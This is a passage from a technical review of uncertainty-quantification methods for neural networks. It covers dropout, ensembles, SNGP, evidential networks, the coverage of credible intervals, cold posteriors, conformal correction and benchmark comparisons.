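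Dropout takes one training run and stores no extra weights, but each prediction needs many passes through the network. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of optical pulse measurements, uses 50 passes for dropout and five members for the ensemble. With those settings, dropout takes less compute to train than the ensemble but ten times as much per prediction.

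### What sets the spread of dropout?

The distribution q has a very restricted shape. In the one-weight model, the objective is lowest at m = 0.8 for every p. The output at x = 1 is then 0.8 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.64p(1 − p). That is 0.16 for p = 0.5 and 0.06 for p = 0.1. The correct variance is 0.2, and the method gives the user no way to determine which p comes closest.

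More data make the problem worse. With 99 observations averaging 1, the best m rises to 0.99 and the two variances to 0.25 and 0.09, while the posterior variance falls to 0.01.

A single unit is an extreme case. Suppose instead that H identical units share the work equally. The standard deviation of their summed output, as a fraction of its mean, is

√(p/((1 − p)H)).

For 50 units this is 14% with p = 0.5 and 5% with p = 0.1. The formula doesn't include the number of observations. A deeper network can learn weights that reduce the noise near the training data, so its spread may shrink with more data, but it need not shrink at the posterior's rate.

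Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argued in 2016 that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data. If nobody tunes the dropout rate on the data, they argued, it is more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble of networks with shared weights than as an approximate posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the rate sets both the strength of regularisation and the size of the reported uncertainty. The rate that gives the best accuracy needn't give the right intervals.

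The best-known reply is concrete dropout, from 2017, which learns the dropout probability p during training. It keeps the objective's entropy term, which pushes p towards one half, while the data push p down, more strongly as observations accumulate. To get a gradient for p, the method replaces each on-or-off z with a continuous value between 0 and 1.

Learning p keeps the same crude family of distributions but makes the spread depend on the data. In the one-weight model, the best p is 0.17 with four observations, which gives a variance of 0.09. With 99 observations, the best p is about 5 × 10⁻²², so the interval has practically no width, although the correct variance is still 0.01. The spread therefore shrinks far too much, whereas with a fixed p it shrank too little. The example exaggerates the problem because the model has only one unit, so no other can take over when it drops out. But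 it shows that learning p makes the spread shrink with more data without guaranteeing that it shrinks by the right amount.

Like mean-field VI, dropout did a poor job of showing uncertainty between clusters of data in the small regression problems of Pearce and colleagues.

### Ensembles with shared weights

BatchEnsemble and Masksembles aim for an ensemble's disagreement without the memory for separate networks. In BatchEnsemble, all members share a weight matrix W, and member m uses

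Wₘ = W ∘ (rₘ sₘᵀ),

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry and rₘ and sₘ are two short lists of trained numbers. The final layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048,000 shared weights, and each member adds 2,048 + 1,000 = 3,048. Five members therefore increase the layer's storage by less than 1%, compared with 400% for four further copies. Since Wₘx = rₘ ∘ (W(sₘ ∘ x)), a GPU can process all the members in one batch. It still has to do about five times the arithmetic of a single network.

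BatchEnsemble's saving may remove most of what makes an ensemble useful. Gillis and Trappenberg report a 2026 finding by Zamyatin and colleagues that its members compute nearly identical functions. The shared matrix receives gradients from every member, and these overwhelm the small adjustments specific to each one. When members are nearly identical, the spread of their predictions is narrow everywhere, including where it should be wide.

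Masksembles, introduced by Durasov and colleagues in 2021, replaces dropout's random patterns with a small fixed set of masks. Each mask switches off particular units and so defines one member of the ensemble. The user chooses how much the masks overlap. If they overlap completely, all members are the same network, and if they don't overlap at all, four masks split a layer of 100 units among four separate networks, with 25 units each. The model is trained once, and a prediction takes one pass per mask. The overlap affects the width of the intervals much as the dropout rate does, but no formula connects the overlap to a prior variance.

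### One pass through one network

When even a few passes take too long, the network has to estimate its uncertainty in a single pass. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) does this by replacing the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, built from random features with normally distributed output weights. It also limits how much each hidden layer can stretch distances, so that inputs far from the training data stay far away in feature space.

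A Gaussian process with a suitable covariance function is uncertain wherever the features are unfamiliar. Take k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and the usual four observations at x = 1. The posterior variance is

v(x) = 1 − 0.8 exp(−(x − 1)²),

so the 95% credible interval widens from ±0.88 at x = 1 to ±1.95 at x = 3 and stays near ±1.96 beyond that. With the tanh feature in the previous section, it stayed at about ±0.88 however far away the input was.

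The distance limit weakens as the network gets deeper. Many image networks consist of blocks that compute x + g(x). If g multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most c < 1, each block preserves at least 1 − c of that distance. With c = 0.5, ten blocks could still shrink it by a factor of about 1,000.

For classification, SNGP usually avoids sampling by shrinking the scores according to their variance, much as the probit approximation does. Prediction takes little more time than an ordinary forward pass, but the network has to be trained with SNGP from the start.

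Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) uses no distribution over weights. It trains a network with similar limits on its layers, then fits a normal distribution to the features of each class. It treats low density at a new input as epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the predicted class probabilities as aleatoric uncertainty.

Density and posterior spread are different quantities. In the one-weight line, x = 0 is far from all the data, so a density method would flag it, but the credible interval there has zero width. Raising the noise variance from 1 to 100 would leave the density of the inputs unchanged but raise the posterior variance at x = 1 from 0.2 to 0.96. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows why density can still do well in tests. The best possible score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the ratio of their density to that of familiar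 ones, which doesn't depend on what the network is predicting. Posterior variance estimates the error that comes from not knowing the true function.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities. For two classes, this is a beta distribution with parameters α and β, which resemble counts of evidence for each class. With α = 17 and β = 8, the mean probability is 68% and the central 95% interval is about 49% to 84%. The logistic example with posterior N(0.8, 0.2) gave almost the same mean and interval.

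The evidential interval comes from values the network has learned to output, whereas the earlier interval came from a prior and a likelihood, so the total α + β = 25 isn't a count of 25 cases. With α = 1.7 and β = 0.8, the interval would be far wider, but the predicted probability for the next label would still be 68%. One label per input therefore isn't enough to determine which total is right.

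The training loss doesn't determine the width of the range either. If the loss is the cross-entropy averaged over the beta distribution, narrowing the distribution around the same mean always lowers the loss, so an extra penalty has to stop the range from collapsing. The strength of that penalty then largely sets the width. Gillis and Trappenberg list sensitivity to this penalty among the method's known weaknesses, along with difficulty calibrating the scale of the evidence and overconfidence far from the data.

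### Copying a random network

Random network distillation uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to reproduce the first's outputs on the training inputs. The second network matches the first well near those inputs and poorly elsewhere, so its error can serve as a measure of uncertainty.

Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks with K outputs, half the average squared copying error has the same distribution as the sample variance of K + 1 separately trained networks. This isn't a posterior variance, because standard ensembles don't follow Bayes' rule even at infinite width. But when they change the function to be copied, the errors have the same distribution as the exact posterior's deviations from its mean.

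The copying network is trained without the labels. This is reasonable because the variance formula for a Gaussian process with known noise doesn't contain them either. But the proof is for the infinite-width limit, and the match is only approximate in a network of practical size.

### Which of them approximate the posterior?

A credible interval under a Gaussian weight prior should respond in a definite way when the modeller changes the prior variance s², but several of these methods have no s². In the table, M is the number of ensemble members and T is the number of random passes.

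| Method | Training runs | Passes per prediction | Relation to the posterior under a Gaussian weight prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | M | M | With weight decay, finds local peaks, but not their widths or correct weights |
| Anchored ensemble | M | M | Approximates it; exact in linear regression if the targets are noisy too |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | T | Approximates it with a very restricted family |
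| BatchEnsemble, Masksembles | 1 | M, in one batch if memory allows | Imitate an ensemble |
| SNGP | 1 | 1 | Approximates it for the output weights only |
| DDU | 1 | 1 | None; measures the density of features |
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | None; learns a distribution over predictions directly |

Methods that approximate the posterior can get its width badly wrong, as dropout and anchoring without noisy targets do in the one-weight model. A method that is not based on a posterior may still produce ranges that contain the truth at the stated rate, but only a coverage test can establish whether it does.

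## Do the credible intervals contain the truth as often as they claim?

Credible intervals usually contain the truth as often as they claim when the model has few parameters and plenty of data. In the one-weight model with a true weight of 3, the 95% credible interval contains the true weight in only 75% of repeated experiments with four observations. This rises to 94% with 99 observations at x = 1, and to 94.9% with 999. With n observations, the prior pulls the estimate toward zero by about 3/n, while the half-width of the interval is about 1.96/√n. The pull shrinks faster than the interval, so it soon becomes negligible.

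The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that the same happens in any sufficiently regular model with a fixed number of parameters. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with the same variance that this estimate has across repeated data sets. For any prior with positive density near the truth, the credible interval then agrees with the confidence interval. *Asymptotic Frequentist Coverage Properties of Bayesian Credible Sets for Sieve Priors* (Rousseau and Szabo, 2016) describes this theorem as the basis for using credible sets in simple models.

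A neural network doesn't meet the conditions. They require different parameter values to give different predictions, but reordering a network's hidden units changes its parameter values without changing its predictions. Many networks also have more weights than observations, and theorists usually let the network grow with the data, so the number of parameters isn't fixed and the unknown is, in effect, a whole function.

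### Why whole functions are harder

Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015), in *Frequentist Coverage of Adaptive Nonparametric Bayesian Credible Sets*, study this problem in a model whose posterior can be computed exactly. They write the unknown function as a sum of waves of increasing frequency, with coefficients θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The data are these coefficients plus independent normal noise of variance 1/n, where n acts as the sample size. The prior for θᵢ is normal with mean zero and variance i^(−1−2α), so a larger α favors smoother functions.

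With α = 1, the prior variance of θᵢ is 1/i³. Its posterior mean is the observed value times n/(i³ + n), and its posterior variance is 1/(i³ + n). Suppose the true coefficients are 1/i, which is typical of a function with a jump. The true value of θ₂₀ is then 0.05. When n is 1,000, its posterior mean is about 0.006 on average and its posterior standard deviation is 0.011, so the average posterior mean is about four posterior standard deviations below the true value.

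These errors add up over the high frequencies. The distance between two functions is defined here as the square root of the summed squared differences between their coefficients. For n = 1,000, the 95% credible ball around the posterior mean has a radius of 0.14, but the true function is typically 0.30 from the centre. For n = 1,000,000, the radius is 0.012 and the distance 0.09. The ball almost never contains the truth, and more data make the mismatch worse. In the one-weight model, the prior's pull shrinks faster than the interval, but here it shrinks more slowly than the ball because there are always higher frequencies at which the prior outweighs the data.

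For a smoother function, with true coefficients 1/i^2.5, the same prior gives a ball that contains the truth almost every time at n = 1,000. According to Szabó and colleagues, coverage is typically good when the prior is rougher than the truth, but can be zero when the prior is smoother. Cox (1993) and Freedman (1999) gave early examples of this failure.

A deliberately rough prior is an unattractive remedy because it makes the estimate worse and nobody knows how smooth the true function is. People usually choose the prior's smoothness α by marginal likelihood, much as they choose the prior variance in a Laplace approximation. Szabó and colleagues prove that this always fails for some functions. Their example has long runs of zero coefficients. If the data can resolve coefficients only up to the end of such a run, the function looks smoother than it is and the credible ball is too small.

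Such functions are rare in several senses, and they have very little probability under every prior in the family. For functions without these gaps, the balls have good coverage if widened by a constant factor. But no method, Bayesian or otherwise, can guarantee coverage at every level of smoothness while keeping its sets as small as possible at each level.

Credible intervals may have more accurate coverage for a smooth summary of the function, such as its average over a range of inputs, than for the function as a whole. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem can hold for the summary even when it fails for the whole function.

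### Contraction is not coverage

Most theorems about Bayesian neural networks concern posterior contraction, which is how fast the posterior gathers around the true function as data accumulate. A posterior contracts at rate εₙ if nearly all of its probability ends up within a large multiple of εₙ of the truth. This limits the error of the estimate and keeps the credible ball from being much wider than εₙ, but the ball can still be too narrow to contain the truth.

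In the example with the jump, the posterior contracts around the truth. The posterior mean is 0.30 away from the truth at n = 1,000 and 0.09 away at n = 1,000,000, and this distance tends to zero as n grows. But the radius shrinks faster, like n^(−1/3) compared with n^(−1/6) for the distance, so coverage goes to zero.

In *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors*, Kong and Kim (2024) proved the first near-optimal contraction result for networks with independent Gaussian weight priors. The posterior contracts around the true function at the rate n^(−β/(2β+d)) times a power of log n, where n is the number of observations, d is the number of inputs and β measures the function's smoothness. Apart from the logarithm, no method can do better over all functions of that smoothness. With β = 1 and one input, halving the error takes eight times as much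 data. With ten inputs it takes 4,096 times as much, although Kong and Kim also prove faster rates for functions composed of parts that each have few inputs.

Earlier proofs needed priors that set most weights to zero or gave high probability to very large weights. These proofs start from a network close to the true function, then show that the prior gives enough probability to weights near that network's. The known constructions without sparsity used weights that grew with the required accuracy, and a Gaussian prior gives large weights too little probability. Kong and Kim found a construction whose weights stay below a fixed bound. Their network still has to grow with n, with a depth proportional to log n and a width that depends on β and d. The theorem is about contraction, so it doesn't show that a 95% credible interval has close to 95% coverage.

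### A thousand repetitions

Franssen and Szabó (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks*, prove a coverage theorem and test it by simulation. Theirs is a last-layer method with one unusual step, splitting the data:

1. Train a network on the first half of the data.
2. Remove its final layer and keep the outputs of the layer before it as fixed features.
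3. Put independent priors on the weights that combine these features. The simulations use N(0, 1).
4. Compute the posterior for those weights from the second half of the data.

Learning the features from one half of the data and their weights from the other avoids using the same observations twice. With normal noise and normal priors, the posterior can be computed exactly, so poor coverage can't be due to errors from a sampler or a variational approximation.

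They tested the method on two functions of one input, each an infinite sum of cosines with coefficients sin(i)/i^1.5 for f₁ and sin(i²)/i^1.5 for f₂. The number of features grows as the cube root of the sample size n, from 10 at n = 1,000 to about 37 at n = 50,000. For each function and sample size, they repeated the procedure 1,000 times and counted how often the 95% credible ball contained the true function. They also tried multiplying the ball's radius by √(log n) and by log n.

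| Function | Radius | n = 1,000 | n = 5,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Plain 95% ball | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| f₁ | Times √(log n) | 89.3% | 89.6% | 84.8% | 92.8% |
| f₁ | Times log n | 95.1% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| f₂ | Plain 95% ball | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| f₂ | Times √(log n) | 83.4% | 69.3% | 73.6% | 0.3% |
| f₂ | Times log n | 93.4% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |

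The plain balls never contained the true function. On average, it was between 2.1 and 3.9 radii from the centre. Bands that limit the largest error at any input, rather than the average error, also had 0% coverage before widening, and 95% to 100% after widening by log n.

Containing a whole function is harder than containing its value at one input, so the pointwise intervals probably missed the truth less often. If the errors were roughly normal and spread evenly over the inputs, those distances would imply that pointwise 95% intervals contain the truth at, as a rough estimate, a third to a half of inputs.

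Widening by log n doesn't give 95% coverage either. At n = 50,000 the factor is 10.8, which makes the ball for f₂ nearly three times as large as it needed to be, on average, to reach the true function. Someone who knew the true function could choose a better factor, but in practice it is unknown. Widening by √(log n) worked reasonably well for f₁ at this sample size but failed almost completely for f₂.

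Franssen and Szabó's proof suggests that the intervals are too narrow because they leave out part of the error. The proof splits the error into the distance from the estimate to the best function that the learned features can express, and the distance from that function to the truth. The posterior over the last layer takes the features as given, so it measures only the first distance.

The theorem guarantees coverage for large n if the radius is multiplied by a constant times log³ n. At n = 1,000, log³ n is about 330, which makes the ball too large to be useful. Franssen and Szabó need such a large factor because the available bounds on a network's error may be too large by a power of log n. Their simulations suggest that a factor of log n is enough, at least for these two functions.

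The theorem also assumes that the features are nearly orthogonal, which rules out features that are almost zero or almost duplicate each other. Some condition like this is necessary. If a trained network has a positive output, we can add a layer with a single unit that passes the output on unchanged. The new network computes the same function, but its last layer has only one weight. Varying that weight scales the whole curve but can't change its shape, so the credible intervals are far too narrow.

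The simulations did not enforce this condition. Franssen and Szabó used standard software, which sometimes produced features that were duplicates or always zero. They also used ordinary dense networks, whereas the theorem covers sparse ones trained to nearly the lowest possible loss. The good coverage after widening is therefore an empirical result that the theorem doesn't explain.

Sheinkman and Wade's HMC intervals for sin(10x)x² were also too narrow, though the cause there may have been their noise prior or their sampler.

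### What does the Gaussian prior contribute?

Franssen and Szabó chose a standard normal prior for the last-layer weights because it gives an exact posterior and fast computation, but their theorem allows any continuous, positive density. A wider prior would not fix the coverage of the plain balls. At n = 1,000 there are 500 observations for about 10 weights, so the data largely determine the posterior in any direction that affects the predictions.

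Kong and Kim's theorem also allows different priors. The prior's density on every bounded region of weights must not fall too fast as the network grows, and Gaussian, Laplace and many hierarchical priors meet this condition.

The variance of a Gaussian prior matters more in a theorem by Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel in *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction* (2026). They wanted one prior that works without adjusting the network to the sample size or to the smoothness of the function. Their networks have one hidden layer of random width, which equals k with probability 2^(−k), for example. Given the width k, the hidden weights have variance 1 and the output weights have variance k^(3/d).

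With one input, then, the prior variance of the output weights is k³. A network of width k may need large output weights to approximate a rough function well, and under the condition in the proof a single weight can be as large as k²/2, which is 200 for k = 20. A normal prior with variance 1 reduces the log density at this weight by 200²/2 = 20,000, far more than the condition permits, while one with variance 20³ = 8,000 reduces it by only 2.5. Heavy-tailed priors such as the Cauchy distribution meet the condition without rescaling.

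This is the opposite of the scaling that turns a wide network into a Gaussian process, where the output variance falls as 1/k. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a prior with unit variance may contract just as fast. Nguyen and colleagues prove their result for a fractional posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power below 1. Extending it to the ordinary posterior would require a further argument to control very large networks.

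The prior can matter more when data are scarce. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) uses Bayesian neural networks to infer the unknown parameters of scientific simulators, some of which are too slow to provide many training examples. Delaunoy designed a prior for this task by specifying plausible functions and then finding a weight prior to match them. The results were less overconfident than those of similar methods without Bayesian neural networks.

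### A point that every interval misses

Nguyen and colleagues also computed pointwise 95% credible intervals, which show that the error can be large in some places even when the average error is small. They simulated noisy observations of |sin(2πx)| and of its square root, with noise variance 1. Both functions drop to zero at x = 1/2 and then rise sharply. They raised the likelihood to the power 0.9, which has roughly the effect of discarding a tenth of the data, so these intervals should be slightly wider than ordinary ones.

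With 4,096 observations and the Gaussian prior, the typical error over all inputs was small, about 0.06 for |sin(2πx)| and 0.08 for its square root. At x = 1/2, where the truth is 0, the results from one simulated run were:

| Function | Prior | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|sin(2πx)\| | Gaussian | 0.156 | 0.003 to 0.281 |
| \|sin(2πx)\| | Uniform | 0.169 | 0.026 to 0.299 |
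| √\|sin(2πx)\| | Gaussian | 0.373 | 0.186 to 0.571 |
| √\|sin(2πx)\| | Uniform | 0.401 | 0.194 to 0.593 |

All four intervals miss the truth, and so do the four from the same run with 1,024 observations. The posterior puts more probability on functions that round off the sharp point, and its spread doesn't include the resulting error. Changing the prior family makes little difference.

This demonstration uses one simulated run and an especially hard point, x = 1/2, so it does not estimate coverage. Nguyen and colleagues state that their intervals have no coverage guarantee. Still, an engineer may care most about the input where a load peaks or a material fails, and a contraction rate for the average error gives little assurance about the error at that input.

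### Cold posteriors

If the posterior under a Gaussian weight prior were a good description of what the data imply, there would be no reason to alter it before making predictions. In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues reported that altering it helped. They raised the posterior density to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T).

A temperature of T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and lowering T makes the distribution more concentrated. Wenzel and colleagues found a "cold posterior effect" in image and text classifiers, which did worse at T = 1 than a single network trained in the usual way, and much better with T well below 1.

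Cooling narrows the credible intervals. It multiplies the variance of a normal posterior by T, which scales the width of every interval by √T. In the one-weight model with four observations, T = 0.1 narrows the 95% interval at x = 1 from 0.8 ± 0.88 to 0.8 ± 0.28. The narrower interval contains only 46% of the true posterior probability. *Priors Matter* (2025) describes cooling as deliberately underestimating uncertainty.

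With 99 observations, for example, a temperature of T = 0.1 shrinks the credible interval for the output from ±0.20 to ±0.06 but barely changes the predictive interval. A temperature chosen for its predictive score can therefore give badly misleading credible intervals.

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that cooling helps because the prior is poor. A normal distribution with the same variance for every weight is convenient, but it may favour functions very unlike real classifiers. Cooling would then compensate by giving the data more influence over the average.

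Izmailov and colleagues attributed the cold posterior effect to data augmentation. Training on randomly flipped and cropped copies gives a network more information than the original images alone, but the likelihood still counts each image once. A somewhat colder posterior is therefore arguably reasonable, although nobody knows how many independent images a set of altered copies is worth. When they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. Removing batch normalisation made no significant difference.

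Image flips and crops can't explain why cooling the posterior would help a text classifier. For film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues sampled the posterior at several temperatures with their full-data HMC and found the best accuracy and likelihood at T = 1. Cooling improved only the calibration error, and only slightly. Wenzel and colleagues had reported a strong effect with the same network and data, so their sampler or its settings probably contributed to that effect.

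Izmailov and colleagues also found that the details of the prior had little effect on predictions. A wide range of prior variances gave good results on both images and text. Very small variances hurt, but every variance they tried still beat ordinary training. They then compared three prior families on the film reviews:

| Prior | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 86.6% | 0.029 | −0.311 |
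| Mixture of two Gaussians | 86.3% | 0.025 | −0.317 |
| Logistic (heavier tails) | 86.9% | 0.024 | −0.304 |

These comparisons used short runs, with 40 samples for each prior variance and 80 for each family, so the small differences in the table may be noise. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture does more than the weight prior to determine which functions are plausible.

Their explanation for the insensitivity to variance gives less reason to trust the credible intervals. A wide prior on the weights favours networks that make very confident predictions. Beyond some point, widening it changes little, because the class probabilities are already close to 0 or 1. The average over many such networks can still be well calibrated. But for some test images, some samples gave the true class a probability near 0 and others gave it one near 1. A 95% credible interval for that probability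 would cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1, largely because of the prior.

Fortuin and colleagues (2022) tested priors modelled on the weights of trained networks. In fully connected networks, heavier-tailed priors improved predictions and reduced the cold posterior effect. In ResNets, priors with correlations between neighbouring weights also improved predictions but slightly strengthened the effect. The Gaussian prior therefore seems to contribute to the cold posterior effect in some networks, but not in all.

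Later work has not confirmed that augmentation fully explains the effect either. According to *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), 2022 research showed that the effect can persist even when the model treats augmentation in a principled Bayesian way. In *Priors Matter*, colder posteriors also did better in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and uses its uncertainty to decide what to explore.

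By November 2026, the approximate inference method had become a third suspected cause of the cold posterior effect. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* leaves out augmentation and varies both the prior and the inference method. If the prior is the main cause, replacing the Gaussian should change the effect under every inference method. If the effect varies more between methods than between priors, part of the apparent fault in the posterior comes from the approximation.

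None of these experiments measured coverage, and better predictions from a cold posterior are not evidence that its narrower intervals have the right coverage. Franssen and Szabó's results suggest that the right coverage may require a warmer posterior. Widening a normal posterior by a factor of log n is equivalent to raising its temperature to (log n)², which is about 48 at n = 1,000 and 117 at n = 50,000. Their problem was regression with one input, so these numbers don't carry over to image classifiers, but the results show that the best temperature for prediction can differ greatly from the one that gives the right coverage.

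### Conformal correction

Conformal prediction corrects the width of intervals by checking them against held-out data. It works with any method that gives a prediction μ(x) and a variance v(x), and the basic version has four steps:

1. Fit the model without using a set of calibration examples.
2. For each calibration example, compute the score |y − μ(x)|/√v(x), its error in predicted standard deviations.
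3. Sort the scores. With m calibration examples and a target of 95%, take the one in position 0.95(m + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
4. For a new input, report μ(x) ± q√v(x).

With 99 calibration examples, q is the 95th smallest score. If the variances are right and the errors are normal, q will be close to 1.96. If the model is overconfident, q might be 4, and every interval doubles in width.

If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among their scores. It therefore has a 95% chance of being in the first 95, in which case the interval contains the new observation. This guarantee doesn't depend on the prior, the likelihood or the quality of the approximation, and it holds for any sample size. With fewer than 19 calibration examples, though, a 95% interval is infinite, because the required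 position doesn't exist.

*CLAPS* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to a last-layer Laplace approximation. Its variance v(x) is the sum of the network's predicted noise variance at x and the posterior variance from the last layer. Training examples with less predicted noise get more weight in the last-layer posterior. On real regression data, coverage was close to the 90% target, and the intervals were modestly more efficient than those of an otherwise identical method without the posterior variance. As training data accumulate, the posterior variance shrinks and the two methods become the same.

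The guaranteed coverage is an average over inputs. If the intervals always contain the observation for 90% of patients but only half the time for the other 10%, their coverage is still the guaranteed 95%. Kim and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't determine how the width is distributed across inputs. A good posterior can still help by making the intervals wider for the patients who need it. The correction multiplies all the widths by the same q, so it can't fix a posterior that is too narrow for some inputs and too wide for others.

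A corrected interval is also no longer a credible interval. Its 95% is the proportion of new observations expected to fall inside their intervals, not the posterior probability, under the Gaussian prior, that the function's value lies in the interval.

If the noise is as likely to be positive as negative, an interval that covers most new observations also can't miss the function too often. When f(x) lies outside the interval, a new observation at x has at least an even chance of lying outside too. An interval that misses 5% of observations therefore misses the function at no more than 10% of inputs on average. But the interval has to allow for the noise, so with plenty of data it is much wider than a credible interval for the function.

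## Which cheaper method does best when they are tested side by side?

Deep ensembles came first or close to it in most of the 2026 comparisons that scored accuracy or how well methods ranked predictions by uncertainty. When researchers checked how often intervals contained the true value, ensembles sometimes came last, and no method did well on every problem.

### Image classifiers

*probly* compares more than twenty methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Its mean-field network averages over 100 draws of the weights, Monte Carlo dropout uses 100 passes, and the ensemble has ten members. Scores are averages over three training runs.

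In selective prediction, a classifier makes no prediction for the inputs with the highest uncertainty. The selective prediction score is the accuracy on the remaining inputs, averaged over all rejection rates. The detection score is the probability that an image from an unfamiliar dataset gets a higher epistemic uncertainty than a familiar image, so 0.5 is chance. The unfamiliar datasets in this table differ clearly from the training images.

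| Method | Selective accuracy, ImageNet | Selective accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Detection, ImageNet | Detection, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.993 | 0.779 | 0.912 |
| Mean-field network | 0.930 | 0.982 | 0.778 | 0.835 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.990 | 0.780 | 0.894 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.993 | 0.821 | 0.901 |
| Variational last layer | 0.917 | 0.994 | 0.708 | 0.861 |
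| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.928 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.991 | 0.767 | 0.884 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.995 | 0.798 | 0.935 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.987 | 0.743 | 0.890 |

The ensemble has the best selective accuracy on both data sets, but it beats a single network by less than one percentage point and takes eight to ten times as much training. SNGP and the evidential network score below the single network in every column.

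The mean-field network did poorly on CIFAR-10. It slightly beat the single network in selective accuracy on ImageNet, but its prior there was centred on already trained weights, so the result is little evidence that it would do as well with the usual Gaussian prior.

The networks in the ImageNet ensemble all started from the same trained weights and differed only through the randomness of further training. Their predictions therefore probably varied less than those of a usual ensemble, whose networks are trained from separate random starts.

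Some of the differences between methods come from the formula used to measure disagreement, not from the networks. The credal wrapper uses the same ten networks as the ensemble. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class, and measures how much the entropy can vary within those limits. This raised the CIFAR-10 detection score from 0.928 to 0.952 without further training.

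### Choosing which data to label

For active learning on CIFAR-10, *probly* starts with 1,000 labelled images and adds 1,000 in each of nine rounds. Test accuracy averaged over the rounds was 0.843 for the ensemble. For a single network, it was 0.794 with randomly chosen images and 0.815 with margin sampling, which picks images whose two most probable classes have nearly equal probabilities.

Most of the ensemble's advantage comes from being a better classifier. With randomly chosen images, it already matched the single network with margin sampling.

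On a synthetic data set with five classes, choosing which points to label by epistemic uncertainty gave worse results than choosing them at random. A single network with randomly chosen points scored 0.875, while the ensemble scored 0.783, dropout 0.655, the Laplace approximation 0.574 and the mean-field network 0.316. Choosing by total uncertainty raised these last four scores to 0.857, 0.822, 0.800 and 0.435 respectively. The suggested reason is that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where extra labels are useful. The mean-field network scored so low that it was probably a poor classifier whatever data it had.

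The best score on this data set, 0.893, came from margin sampling with a single network trained with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. Neither this method nor DDU has a distribution over weights, yet DDU detected unfamiliar images better than the ensemble on CIFAR-10. High scores on these tasks are therefore not evidence that a method approximates the posterior closely.

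### Why the rankings change

Detection and selective prediction depend only on how a method ranks inputs by uncertainty. If we divide every posterior standard deviation by ten, a ranking by standard deviation stays the same, and so does any score based on it. But an interval meant to contain 95% of a normal posterior's probability would then contain only about 16%.

Log-likelihood and calibration error are both calculated from the predicted probabilities, but they can also rank methods differently. *Ribbon* (Gibson, Tipton and colleagues, 2026) trained a deliberately small network on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The ensemble had the best negative log-likelihood, 0.458, compared with 0.486 for a Laplace approximation over all the weights and 0.538 for dropout. The Laplace approximation had the lowest calibration error, 0.079, compared with 0.098 for the ensemble and 0.130 for dropout.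 The ensemble was almost two percentage points more accurate than the Laplace approximation. Log-likelihood rewards accuracy directly but calibration error doesn't, so a less accurate classifier can have a lower calibration error by being less confident.

Paplhám and colleagues tested whether the common tasks measure the same kind of uncertainty. They compared fourteen methods by how well their epistemic scores identify regret, the part of a network's expected error that a perfect predictor would avoid. Suppose 70% of people label an image as a cat and the network gives that label a probability of 90%. The network's expected log loss is 0.76. A perfect predictor would assign it 70% and have an expected loss of 0.61, so the regret is 0.15.

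Computing regret requires many labels per image. CIFAR-10H provides about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and the researchers treated the share of labels each class received as its true probability. They ranked the methods on each task and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

| Ranking compared with the regret ranking | Agreement on CIFAR-10H | Median on other image collections |
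|---|---|---|
| Detection of unfamiliar images | 0.18 for similar images, 0.04 for clearly different ones | 0.21 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 |

Random variation in training doesn't explain the low figures, because regret rankings from two training runs on CIFAR-10H agreed at 0.93.

Selective prediction agrees so well because the images with the largest total error on CIFAR-10H are almost exactly those with the largest regret. But on one collection of tree photographs, agreement fell from 0.98 for networks trained on one label per image to 0.25 for networks trained on the full set of human labels. Most of the remaining error in the networks trained on the full set was aleatoric, so total error no longer indicated regret.

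Even the true regret can be a poor basis for choosing images in active learning. When Paplhám and colleagues used it to choose images for networks trained on one label each, average accuracy was typically about 4% lower than with random choices. A label is most useful when it improves predictions for many other inputs, and labelling an unusual image with high regret may not do that.

The study used one architecture per data set and three to five training runs. Its implementations and some of its trained networks came from *probly*, and the two share authors, so it isn't an independent check of that benchmark. The study's regret includes every kind of error that a perfect predictor would avoid, such as errors from incomplete training, whereas a posterior describes only uncertainty about the weights under the assumed model.

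### Do the intervals contain the truth?

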